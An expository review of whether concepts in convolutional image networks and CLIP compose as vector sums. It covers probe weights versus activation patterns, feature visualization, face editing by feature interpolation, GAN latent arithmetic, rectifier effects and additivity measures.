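Sub-concepts make a sum of single concept vectors harder to interpret. Net2Vec's segmentation cluster for "sky" includes both "blue" and "white", as we would expect if one vector has to detect both clear and overcast skies, but "green is to grass as blue is to sky" is true only of clear skies. Concept sums could still hold across sub-concepts, since the offset between near cars and near trucks could be the same as the offset between distant cars and distant trucks.

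## Does the word-embedding evidence carry over to convolutional networks?

Fong and Vedaldi's four sums are thin evidence on their own, and much of their credibility comes from the king and queen result. Schwalbe treats the two as one finding. Written out in steps, the argument from analogy is:

1. Word embeddings encode relations between words as offsets.
2. Concept vectors in convolutional networks are the same kind of object as word embeddings.
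3. The reported image sums show the same regularity as the word sums.
4. Therefore, convolutional networks express concepts as sums and differences of other concepts.

The analogy from word embeddings to convolutional networks is reasonable if the two share whatever makes word vectors compose linearly. Researchers have a fairly good idea of what that is, so we can check whether convolutional networks have it too.

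### Offsets in word embeddings

The best support for the first premise comes from grammatical inflections. But "green is to grass as blue is to sky" relates a thing to its colour, which counts as world knowledge, and shuffling the pairs made little difference for that type of relation.

The premise only requires some relations to have offsets, so it gives us no reason to expect one for colours in particular. Image networks could plausibly represent colours more regularly than word embeddings do, because a photograph of grass shows its colour, while a text about grass may never mention it. However, this argument is about images and doesn't rely on the word-embedding result.

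### Filters in the role of context words

One objection to the second premise is that word offsets and concept vectors arise differently. Word offsets follow from co-occurrence statistics, which training compresses into all the embeddings at once. AlexNet learned to classify photographs, and Fong and Vedaldi later fitted a separate probe for each concept. Neither step has an obvious counterpart to those statistics.

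There is a better reply to this than the literature usually gives. Net2Vec turns each filter's activation at a position into 1 if it exceeds the filter's threshold and 0 otherwise, so a probe's input is in effect a list of the filters that fire there. Suppose the filters fire independently of each other, both where the concept is present and where it is absent. The probe that best estimates the probability of the concept then gives each filter the weight

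w = log [p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))],

where p₁ is the share of positions with the concept at which the filter fires, and p₀ is the share of other positions. If firing is rare, the weight is close to log(p₁/p₀). If the concept is also rare, p₀ is close to the filter's overall firing rate, and the weight is close to the PMI between the concept and the filter. Each concept vector would then be a row of a PMI table, with filters in place of context words.

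The condition for linear analogies carries over as well. Grass + blue − green would equal sky if, for every filter, the firing rate on grass divided by the rate on green things equalled the rate on sky divided by the rate on blue things. Some colour filters might satisfy this, but a filter for fine, blade-like texture would not. It fires much more on grass than on green things in general, but because sky is smooth, it fires no more on sky than on blue things in general.

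So the second premise is partly right. Under favourable assumptions, the vectors have the same mathematical form. But the word-embedding evidence carries over only if the firing rates also have the regularity that makes word analogies work, and there is little reason to think they do for grass and sky.

### Co-occurrence in photographs

Photographs also have co-occurrence structure, since sky appears with clouds and pillows appear with beds. A comparison by Fong and Vedaldi suggests indirectly that this structure matters: distances between their classification vectors agreed with word2vec better than distances between their segmentation vectors did. Co-occurrence could explain this, because classification probes can use a concept's surroundings, much as word2vec uses neighbouring words. However, the published sums use the segmentation vectors, which have less in common with word2vec.

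### What a linear output layer favours

Another reply concerns how the network produces its answer. The last layer of a classifier is linear. It gives each class y a weight vector u_y and a constant b_y, and scores the class by u_y · h + b_y, where h is the vector of activations in the layer before. If the network estimates probabilities correctly, then for any two classes y and z,

(u_y − u_z) · h + b_y − b_z = log [p(y | image) / p(z | image)].

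This resembles the equation for word2vec, with classes in place of context words. Suppose that adding stripes to an image multiplies the odds of zebra against horse by the same factor whatever else the image shows, and that every other pair of classes also has its own fixed factor. Then the offset for stripes must be the same for every image in all directions that affect the differences between class scores.

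There may not be many such directions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations before its output layer and usually 1,000 classes, so the differences between class weights span at most 999 dimensions, leaving at least 1,049 unconstrained. Training also gives little information about most of the odds, because each photograph has a single label, and the label "sofa" doesn't indicate whether a striped sofa looks more like a zebra than a horse. The AlexNet sums come from conv5, which has two nonlinear layers between it and the output layer.

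The equation is more useful when images have several labels. In *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on such images, summing the losses for each image's labels. They found that by the end of training, the average activations for images labelled both "bird" and "cat" point in the same direction as the sum of the averages for "bird" alone and "cat" alone.

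To test this, they measured the angle between each two-label average and the matching sum, then divided it by the average over all pairings, matching or not. This ratio fell towards zero in four architectures on multi-label versions of a handwritten-digit dataset and the photograph dataset CIFAR-10, and in ResNets on real photographs of house numbers.

This is direct evidence that convolutional networks can represent a combination as a sum. Li and colleagues also prove that the sums are optimal for this loss if the rest of the network can place each image's activations anywhere, and if every class appears equally often among images with the same number of labels. The proof therefore depends on the loss and the linear output layer, and would also apply to a network without convolutions.

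This result gives less support to the grass and sky sum. It concerns only labels that the network learned to output, and only the last layer of activations. The sum of "bird" and "cat" represents an image containing both, which is different from taking the green out of grass. The single-label averages also end up at equal angles to each other, with a cosine of −1/9 if there are ten classes, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck". In Net2Vec's vectors and in word embeddings, related concepts are near each other.

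Even here, the offset is constant when one label replaces another, but generally not when a label is added. The average vector for images with two labels is C₂ times the sum of the labels' class weight vectors, and the average for images with one label is C₁ times that label's weight vector. Replacing "dog" with "bird" in a two-label image therefore gives the same offset whatever the other label is. But adding "dog" to a cat image gives an offset of C₂ × dog + (C₂ − C₁) × cat, which depends on the cat vector unless C₁ and C₂ are equal.

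Correlated labels may also disturb the sums. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, argue that when some labels are more common than others, the average for a combination of labels is a weighted sum whose weights depend on how often each label occurs. The equal weights that Li and colleagues found would then be a special case. In the attribute model of word embeddings, additivity also comes from attributes acting independently, so the co-occurrence statistics of photographs are not enough to show that the word-embedding evidence carries over.

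Ma and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, and one of their examples contains a mistake. In this example, four labels occur only in the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ma and colleagues say the labels carry no information about the contrast between the pairs. By their own definition, the missing information is about the contrast within each pair, since labels 1 and 2 always occur together, as do 3 and 4.

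Additivity might instead come from using the same representation for many tasks. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that learning several tasks led feedforward networks to form abstract representations, which let them learn new tasks from a few examples. This fits with the theorem by Uselis and colleagues that some kinds of generalisation require additive embeddings. It is unclear whether sorting photographs into 1,000 classes counts as many tasks or as one.

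### Probe weights are not activation directions

The published sums add probe weights, so even if activations were additive, that would not by itself show that these vectors add. Researchers often confuse probe weights with the direction from one set of activations to another. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) defines a concept vector as the direction from activations without the concept to activations with it, then notes that most people take it from a classifier's weights. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the weights as pointing from one concept's activations to the other's.

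Neuroscientists have had the same problem with classifiers for brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the pattern, which describes how a signal appears in the measurements, from the weights, which extract the signal. As in the example of stripes and brightness, a large weight on a channel doesn't mean the signal is present in that channel. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue.

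One case in which we can work out the relation exactly is linear discriminant analysis. Suppose the activations follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ when the concept is present and μ₀ when it is absent, and with the same covariance matrix Σ in both cases. Σ contains the variance of each filter's activation and the covariance of each pair. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at h is

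−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀).

Because Σ is the same in both terms, the parts that are quadratic in h cancel. What remains is h · Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) plus a constant, so the best probe is linear and its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Haufe and colleagues give an example with two channels whose means are (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first channel's mean differs. The variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The formula gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first despite carrying no signal. The weights are about 63 degrees away from the difference of the means. The weighted sum still separates the conditions better than the first channel alone. Its correlation with the true condition is 0.92, compared with 0.83.

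### When probe weights inherit additivity

Write d for a concept's difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose these differences add up exactly:

d(sky) = d(grass) + d(blue) − d(green).

If all four probes have the same Σ, multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives

w(sky) = w(grass) + w(blue) − w(green).

Multiplying by Σ converts the weights back to differences of means, so under these conditions an exact sum holds among the weights if and only if it holds among the differences of means. In that case, the objection that probe weights are the wrong object no longer holds.

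Approximate sums are less certain to carry over between averages and weights. In Haufe and colleagues' example, Σ⁻¹ stretches one direction about 20 times as much as the perpendicular direction, so a small error in a sum of averages can become a large error in the sum of weights, or the other way round. The published image sums are only approximate, so using averages could change which concept is nearest to the sum.

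Net2Vec also doesn't satisfy the condition that the probes share Σ. It trains the probe for sky on photographs that contain sky and the probe for grass on photographs that contain grass, so the covariances come from different images. Its 0-or-1 inputs cause a further problem, because the variance of such an input is p(1 − p), where p is how often the filter fires. If a filter fires at 10% of positions with sky and 0.5% of positions without it, its variance is 0.09 with sky and about 0.005 without. The filters useful for detecting a concept are those that fire at a different rate when it is present, and a different rate almost always means a different variance. When the covariances differ, each concept has its own matrix in place of Σ⁻¹, so adding the concepts' averages no longer guarantees that their weights add too.

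Scaling every vector to unit length, as Net2Vec does, breaks exact equality even when the original vectors add up exactly. Suppose three concepts have the weights (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), so that the third is the sum of the first two. After scaling, the first two add up to (1, 1), which is about 27 degrees away from the third. Word-analogy tests often scale their vectors too, so tests on both words and images can miss a real sum.

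Fong and Vedaldi found that for 82% of concepts in conv5, a filter's probe weight correlated significantly with how well that filter alone segmented the concept. This suggests that the weights partly reflect which filters respond to the concept. But with 256 filters, even a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at their threshold. They also set negative weights to zero before computing the correlation, which removes many of the weights that cancel other signals.

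The distinction disappears in Li and colleagues' networks. At the end of training, the output weights for each class point in the same direction as the average activations for images with only that label. This applies to the classes the network learned to output, not to a colour that someone probes for later.

Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the filters to comparable ranges also brought probe weights closer to the direction in which a concept changes the activations, though the difference of averages remained closer. For existing probes, Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. Applying this correction to the Net2Vec vectors would show whether "sky" is still the answer.

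### Short sums and long ones

One objection to the third premise, that the image sums show the same regularity, is that such sums can be trivial. If Net2Vec's 682 vectors span the space, weighted sums of them can produce any list of 256 numbers, so a long sum with freely chosen weights is no evidence that a network builds one concept from others.

The published sums avoid this version of the objection, since they have two or three terms with coefficients of plus or minus one. But for a given target, the other 681 concepts can form about 157 million sums of the form a + b − c. If all the vectors were random, the best of these sums would have a cosine of about 0.3 with the target, well above the 0.17 for "sky". Fong and Vedaldi presumably chose sums that made sense to them and did not search for the best one. Still, a short sum is informative only if someone chooses it before looking at the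 vectors.

A composed vector should also predict something. Grass + blue − green is a set of 256 weights, so we could use it to mark the sky in photographs without training on any labelled sky. If it did this nearly as well as a trained probe, and better than the weights for "blue" alone, we would learn something useful about AlexNet even if the cosine were low. The published results show why a list of nearest concepts is a weaker test. For person − torso, the two nearest concepts are "foot", at 0.12, and "hand", but "grass" and "mountain pass" come next, not far behind at 0.09.

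### Describing a network and showing what it computes

Even if the sums passed all these checks, the conclusion would not follow, because a relation between probes describes the activations but doesn't show that the network uses that relation to compute anything. AlexNet has no internal probe for sky, and none of its layers adds the vector for blue to the vector for grass. For the network to use the sum, its later layers would have to recognise sky partly through the same directions they use for grass, blue and green.

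The relation could even come from the photographs rather than from training. The outputs of random filters still carry colour information, so probes on an untrained AlexNet might also place "sky" near "blue" and "grass" near "green". If grass + blue − green were closest to "sky" there too, the result would be due to the colours and textures in BRODEN.

Vector sums would be a useful description if they let researchers predict the vector for a concept without labelled images, even if the network's later layers don't use such sums. Fong and Vedaldi's own claims are similarly modest. They write that the arithmetic gives "meaningful results", and they call their approach "limited by its linear nature". The stronger claim that convolutional networks express concepts through other concepts requires evidence from interventions on the activations.

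### Tests for a sound version of the argument

A convincing version of the argument would have to pass most of these tests:

1. Choose the sums and their correct answers before fitting any vectors, and report the failures. The sums should beat rules that leave out a term, and true pairs should beat shuffled ones.
2. Fit all the concepts on the same images, then repeat the sums with differences of averages and without scaling the vectors to unit length. A sum that holds only for probe weights is a result about detection.
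3. Refit the vectors with other starting weights and other samples of images, and check that the answers stay the same.
4. Run the same sums on an untrained network with the same architecture, and on raw pixels.
5. Use each sum as a detector for the target concept, and compare it with a trained probe and with the best single concept in the sum.
6. Count how often each filter fires on each concept, and check whether the sums that succeed are those with matching firing ratios. This would test whether image sums have the same kind of origin as word analogies.
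7. Train networks on images in which two properties vary independently and on images in which they are correlated, and compare how well sums predict the activations for combinations.
8. Add the sum to a network's activations, and compare the effect on later layers with the effect of putting the target concept in the photograph.

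## Adding directions inside a convolutional network and watching the result

To learn what a direction in activation space does, researchers have to change the activations, or the image that produces them, and observe the result. Such experiments on convolutional networks have produced some persuasive pictures, including a mosaic without colour and men with new moustaches. It is easy to read too much into these pictures, because several would look just as good if the network's concepts did not compose linearly.

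### Images that excite two filters at once

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out to show what the filters of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, respond to. To make an image, they start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a filter's activations, adjust all the pixels slightly to raise those activations, and repeat. Without further constraints, this mostly produces fine speckle that activates the filter strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognizable. Shifting, rotating or resizing the image a little before each step suppresses the speckle, because a pattern then has to activate the filter despite small changes in position, angle and size.

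The method combines two filters by raising the sum of their activations. This sum is v · h, where h is the list of activations and v has a 1 for each of the two filters and a 0 for the rest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined a filter for black-and-white images with a filter for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic, which reminded them of word2vec's arithmetic.

The resemblance is loose because the method finds an image that satisfies two detectors at once, which requires only two readable concepts that can occur together. It would succeed even in the earlier example where the concepts could be read out but the offsets weren't constant. The embeddings there were (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 2). The sum of the two coordinates is highest for (3, 2), the embedding for both concepts together, so the method would produce an image with both.

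One sensible picture from a chosen pair of filters doesn't prove much if people can also make sense of many random directions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in activation space seemed as meaningful as single filters, while Bau and colleagues found that single filters were interpretable more often. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert fall in between, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single filters. The result would be more convincing if, over many pairs, people could name both filters behind each picture without being told which had been used.

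### Synthetic images and photographs

Images made this way may also be a poor guide to how a network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) visualised the output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for one known class. They ran each visualisation through the network and compared the activations it produced at each layer with those produced by photographs. On their similarity scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

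Over the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. The activations for photographs of cats differed about as much from those for the "cat" visualisation as from those for photographs of airplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The difference in the earliest layers might not matter, since a visualisation can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. The difference in the middle layers is more of a concern, because researchers have used visualisations to identify detectors for parts of objects there.

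Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which a unit's visualisation is unrelated to its behaviour. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from visualisations and switches between two signals accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a donut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody would train such a network by accident, but any visualisation finds only the input that activates a unit most, and two units can share that input while responding differently to all others.

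They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Their experiments concern single units, so they don't refute the mosaic result. The obvious follow-up is to run ordinary photographs of mosaics, in colour and in black and white, through the network and check whether removing the colour shifts the activations the same way it does for other subjects.

### Adding an attribute to a face

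A method called Deep Feature Interpolation comes closer to testing constant offsets, because it takes an offset from one set of photographs and adds it to another. Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, used it to edit photographs of faces with VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to classify objects. To give a man a moustache, they take the average activations of faces with moustaches, subtract the average for faces without, and add the difference to the activations of the new face:

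φ(x) + αw, where w = average φ(with) − average φ(without).

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, and α sets the strength of the change. The concept vector w is a difference of averages, not a probe's weights.

The sum is a list of activations, so the last step is to find an image that produces it. The method adjusts an image's pixels until its activations match the sum as closely as possible, while penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The activations come from three layers at different depths, because deep layers are better for the arithmetic and shallower ones keep the detail needed to reconstruct a picture.

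Upchurch and colleagues used Deep Feature Interpolation to test six changes, such as adding glasses or making a face look older, on 38 photographs of men from a public collection. They compared the results with those of AEGAN, a network trained to generate faces. In a blind test, 136 online workers chose the image that best showed the new attribute while preserving the person's identity. The workers preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall. The ratio was lowest for ageing, at 4.6 to 1, and highest for glasses, at 38 to 1.

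AEGAN also edits faces by adding vectors, so this comparison doesn't test whether adding vectors is the right operation. According to Upchurch and colleagues, AEGAN often produced the right attribute but changed the person. The workers' preference therefore probably reflects how well each method reconstructs a face. The evidence for a constant offset is that an offset measured on other men's faces produced a recognisable moustache or pair of glasses on a new face.

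The edits can succeed even if the offset for a moustache differs between young and old faces, because the method computes a new w for every photograph, using only the 100 most similar faces with the attribute and the 100 most similar without it. When the team used the same method to fill in missing parts of faces and averaged too many neighbours, one result had a nose with two tips because the average mixed faces turned left with faces turned right.

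The faces also have to be aligned, with eyes and mouths in the same places. The vector w has a separate entry for each filter at each position, about a million for a 200 by 200 image. Suppose a moustache raises one filter's activation by 1 wherever it appears. If the faces are aligned, w has an entry of 1 at the upper lip. If the moustaches are spread evenly over ten positions, w has ten entries of 0.1, and adding it would leave a faint smear. A successful edit therefore uses a vector for "moustache at this place", which is more specific than the concept "moustache". Some results on photographs of shoes, which were not perfectly aligned, had ghostly double outlines. Upchurch and colleagues also note that the method cannot rotate an object or change its shape.

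The reconstruction may hide some failures of the arithmetic. The activations in φ(x) are never negative, because the layers set negative sums to zero. But w can have negative entries, for example where a moustache covers skin, and adding these to activations of zero gives negative values, which no image can produce. The method then returns the image whose activations are the closest it can find. The distance between those activations and φ(x) + αw would be a useful measure of how far the sum lies from the activations of any real picture.

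Controls would help to interpret the edits. A random vector with a million entries would be too weak a control, because adding it would change the features at neighbouring positions in unrelated ways, and the result would resemble noise. A better control is the difference between the averages of two randomly chosen groups of faces, scaled to the length of w. Repeating the edits with an untrained VGG-19 would show how much they depend on training, since adding a blurred pair of glasses to an aligned face might partly work even with raw pixels. Training may matter, because in early experiments features from VGG-19 worked better than those from VGG-Face, a network trained on faces. Upchurch and colleagues attribute this difference to the variety of the object photographs used to train VGG-19.

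### Arithmetic on a generator's input

The best-known face arithmetic is a year older and uses the input vectors of an image generator instead. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained DCGAN, a convolutional generator that turns a list of 100 random numbers, z, into an image. A second network learns to distinguish the generator's images from photographs, and the generator learns to fool it. Citing king − man + woman, Radford and colleagues picked generated faces that showed certain visual concepts, added and subtracted their z vectors, and fed the result to the generator. The new face had the expected combination of properties.

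These sums act on the generator's input, z. No network computed z from a photograph, so it is not an activation vector for an image, and its arithmetic shows nothing about how a classifier represents faces. The arithmetic does show that training on unlabelled images can produce a space in which some properties have roughly constant offsets. Pose is the clearest case. Radford and colleagues averaged samples of faces looking left and right to compute a "turn" vector, and adding varying amounts of it to the inputs for other faces reliably turned their heads. Doing the arithmetic on pixels gave only noisy overlaps of several faces, so the generator contributed something that the raw images lack.

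Sums of single examples were unstable, so the published sums use the average z of three examples for each concept. Averaging presumably helps by cancelling whatever is particular to one face, but it may also help by reducing the variance. If a, b and c are independent random inputs, each entry of a − b + c has three times the variance of an entry in a single input, so the sum often lies outside the range on which the generator was trained. Replacing each term with the average of three examples divides the variance by three, which brings the sum back to the normal spread. Most inputs in that range give a plausible face, so the test is whether the face has the right attributes. Radford and colleagues report examples but no success rate.

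They also intervened inside the generator. They marked 52 windows by hand in generated pictures of bedrooms and trained a probe to detect windows from the activations of one convolutional layer. They then removed all 200 filters with a positive weight in the probe. In new pictures, the generator mostly stopped producing windows, sometimes replacing them with similar objects such as doors and mirrors. The layout of the room stayed much the same, but image quality fell. Unlike the face sums, this tests whether a concept's probe weights identify activations that matter for the output. But some of the 200 filters may help the probe without representing windows. Removing 200 other filters for comparison would have shown how much of the effect was specific to windows.

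### Sums built into a network's weights

In all these experiments, a researcher chose what to add. Networks also compute sums of their own, because every filter adds up the previous layer's activations using learned weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several of these sums in InceptionV1. One filter in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining evidence for windows in the upper part of the area it covers with evidence for wheels in the lower part.

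The car detector is better evidence than grass + blue − green that a network builds one concept from others, because the sum is part of the computation that produces the detector's activations. The two sums are different, though, because grass + blue − green compares vectors within one layer, while the car detector adds activations in one layer to produce an activation in the next. The detector also uses the positions of the parts. It should activate less for wheels above windows than for windows above wheels, so "wheels plus windows" leaves out part of what it computes.

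Every filter computes a sum of this kind, so finding one is informative only if its main terms make sense together. This needs checking, because a person can invent a plausible explanation for many sets of weights. Olah and colleagues checked most thoroughly on filters that detect curves. These filters receive positive weights from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The team then set the weights of a new network by hand to match this description. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the handmade filters approximate the responses of the learned ones to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations. A similar reconstruction of the car detector would provide comparable evidence for its explanation.

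The car detector also shows why concept vectors can be hard to add. In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car signal over several filters that mainly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. Superposition saves filters, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. But adding the "car" vector to this layer's activations also raises the activations of dog detectors. Whether later layers then compute "car", "dog" or a mixture depends on what else is in the image.

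### Why a rectifier limits addition

The rectifier (ReLU), which sets a filter's negative sums to zero, is enough on its own to break additivity. Suppose a simplified car detector has the activation

max(0, 2 × wheels + 2 × windows − 3),

where "wheels" and "windows" are 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Wheels | Windows | Before the rectifier | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
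| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the rectifier, each part adds 2 whether or not the other is present. After the rectifier, neither part has any effect alone, so adding their separate effects would give an activation of 0 for the combination, but the actual activation is 1. The rectifier turns a sum into something like a logical "and", which is useful for a car detector because it should not respond to every window.

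Addition still works as long as the filter stays active. If wheels and windows are both at 1, raising either by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2, and raising both raises it by 0.4. Addition fails when a change crosses the threshold. Removing the wheels would lower the activation from 1 to −1, but the rectifier stops it at 0. For any two inputs x and y, max(0, x + y) equals max(0, x) + max(0, y) unless x and y have opposite signs.

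The same holds for a whole network of filters and rectifiers. As long as every later filter stays on the same side of its threshold, the effect of a step along a concept vector on the output is exactly proportional to the step's length, and the effects of two steps add. Kim and colleagues' directional derivatives meet this condition because they measure an infinitesimal step. An edit large enough to add a moustache will usually switch some filters on and others off. Adding the separate effects then gives only an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how much those filters affect the output.

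Rectifiers can also make two concepts cancel. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before later filters combine them. In a simplified version, if L and R are the evidence for a head facing left and right, the combined activation is

max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L).

The result is 1 if only one of L and R is 1, but 0 if both are, where addition would predict 2. The actual circuit is less extreme, but Olah and colleagues note that it has some properties of an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

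### Combining neurons in CLIP

Some of the most striking sums come from CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied versions whose image encoder is a ResNet, so it is convolutional until its final step. Many of the filters in the last convolutional layer, which they call neurons, respond to a theme instead of a shape. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to respond to several unrelated things.

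To see how neurons combine, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using as few neurons as possible. With an average of only three neurons per class, the right class was among the classifier's top five answers for 56.4% of images. This is poor by current standards but far above the 0.5% expected by chance. Short sums of nameable neurons therefore have some ability to predict an image's class, which has not been tested for the Net2Vec sums. But the classifier learned its weights from labelled images, so the result is evidence that classes can be read out from a few neurons. It doesn't show that the network contains a vector for each class that equals the sum.

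Words can also supply the weights. In *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, OpenAI writes that the concepts in these neurons form a "simple algebra", and that a linear approximation to CLIP's final step turns any caption into a set of weights on them. For "intimate", the result is a soft smile plus hearts minus sickness. OpenAI calls this reductive, since people can share intimate moments with someone who is ill. But a negative weight in a detector may only correct for another signal. If photographs of people visiting the sick also contain soft smiles, subtracting sickness helps to exclude those photographs, regardless of what CLIP represents about intimacy.

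Other concepts did not break down this way. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and no neat decomposition into concepts such as "California" and "city". The information must be in the activations, perhaps as a direction spread over many neurons or in a nonlinear form.

Goh and colleagues reproduced the king and queen sum in the image network using pictures of printed words. In some cases, king − man + woman gave "queen", provided they ignored neurons that respond to spelling, such as one for "-ing". This probably worked because CLIP learned to match images with captions that already contained the relations between such words. The result therefore doesn't show that photographs of kings and queens would form a parallelogram. Because the sum worked only in some cases, it's also unclear how well it would work under controls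 like Linzen's.

The printed words also show how cosines depend on the origin. Pictures of "Terrorism" and "Muslim", a pair that Goh and colleagues use to illustrate bias in CLIP, have a cosine of about 0.98, but nearly all pictures of words have high cosines with each other because they share black text on a white background. After subtracting the average over 10,000 words, the team got 0.52 for the similar pair "Terrorist" and "Muslims". This is still the highest value for "Terrorist" with any word that does not contain "terror", so the bias is real, but the 0.98 comes mostly from the shared background.

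Adding text to an image is a rough way to test the effect of changing a network's activations. One neuron in CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to the text "$$$", and OpenAI could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding such text to activate the neuron. When the word "iPod" was written eight times over an image of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The activations may still have contained evidence for a meerkat, because the percentages have to add up to 100 and a large increase for one class lowers the others. Text also activates many neurons at once, so neither result isolates the effect of a single direction.

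Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, worked out that the final embedding of CLIP's ResNet can be split into an exact sum only at the network's last step. Each block adds its output to its input, but a rectifier follows each addition, so the contributions of earlier blocks can't be separated. In the last step, several attention heads each take a weighted average over the positions in the image and map the neurons into the final embedding. The embedding is the sum of one contribution for each combination of neuron and head.

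One test of whether each neuron pushes the embedding in a fixed direction replaced the neuron's total contribution with the closest match along a single direction. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%, and with four directions per neuron it was 70.0%. A single direction is therefore a good approximation, but not an exact one. It is inexact because a neuron has different effects through different attention heads, and the image determines how much each head contributes. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is largest for butterflies on clothing.

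With a separate direction for each pair of neuron and head, accuracy stayed at 70.7%, because each pair's contribution in the last step is a number multiplied by a fixed row of weights. Bu and Gandelsman got a more informative result by replacing the least important 80% of pairs with their average contributions, which lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Steering is still not linear, even though the sum of contributions is exact, because the heads use the same activations to compute how much weight to give each position. Adding a vector to the activations can change those weights, and with them the contributions of all the other neurons.

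## Do image embeddings break down into sums of concept vectors?

Fong and Vedaldi reported the answers to four sums they had chosen. More recent work tests whole grids of combinations, such as ten colours by ten shapes, and measures how much of the variation among the embeddings is explained by adding a vector for each image's colour to one for its shape. By this measure, current image encoders are partly additive, and more so than an untrained one. However, the largest study tested only transformers, so its results do not apply directly to convolutional networks.

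### Measuring additivity on a grid

The test compares every embedding on the grid with the best additive fit, which comes from averaging the embeddings that share a value, as described earlier. The score is the share of variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from embeddings to fitted sums) / (sum of squared distances from embeddings to their mean).

A score of 1 means that the embeddings are exactly additive, and 0 means that the averages explain nothing.

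R² can be high even when the interaction is large. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 2), the earlier example of readout without constant offsets. Their mean is (1, 0.75), and their squared distances from it add up to 8.75. The best additive fit leaves an interaction term of plus or minus (0.5, 0.25) at each point, and the squares of these add up to 1.25. R² is therefore 1 − 1.25/8.75, or about 0.86. But the parallelogram predicts (1, 1) for the fourth point, which is about 2.2 away from its actual position, while no two of the other three points are more than 1.5 apart. The parallelogram's error is four times as long as the interaction term because it combines the additive fit's errors at all four corners.

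Small grids also produce high scores by chance. Four random points have three independent differences between them, and an additive fit can match two of them with its two offsets, so it explains two thirds of the variance on average. For a grid with N combinations and one random embedding for each, the expected R² is

[(n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + …] / (N − 1),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of values for each concept. That is 0.5 for three colours and three shapes, but only 0.18 for ten of each. The 0.86 for the four points is less impressive next to a chance level of 0.67.

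Natural photographs can score low for reasons other than interaction between the concepts. A photograph of a small white bird also shows a particular species, pose and background, which move its embedding away from the sum of "small" and "white". To reduce these effects, researchers can average many photographs of each combination before fitting the sums, or use generated images in which nothing else varies.

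### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues applied the averaging method to CLIP's embeddings of captions of the form "an image of a [attribute] [object]", averaging all those that share an attribute or an object. They call the resulting vectors "ideal words" because each stands for a concept without being the embedding of any actual word.

They tested them by classifying photographs from MIT-States, a dataset that labels each image with an attribute and an object. The usual method with CLIP compares each photograph with a caption for every possible attribute-object pair. If caption embeddings are additive, one vector per attribute and one per object are enough.

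| Vectors compared with each photograph | Number of vectors | Attribute right | Object right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for every combination | 28,175 | 16.2% | 47.8% | 7.7% |
| Captions naming only an attribute or an object | 360 | 19.3% | 49.3% | 10.0% |
| Ideal words | 360 | 21.4% | 50.8% | 11.5% |

Dropping the interaction term improved accuracy here, but on a dataset of shoes, the full captions got both labels right slightly more often than ideal words did (12.4% vs. 10.8%).

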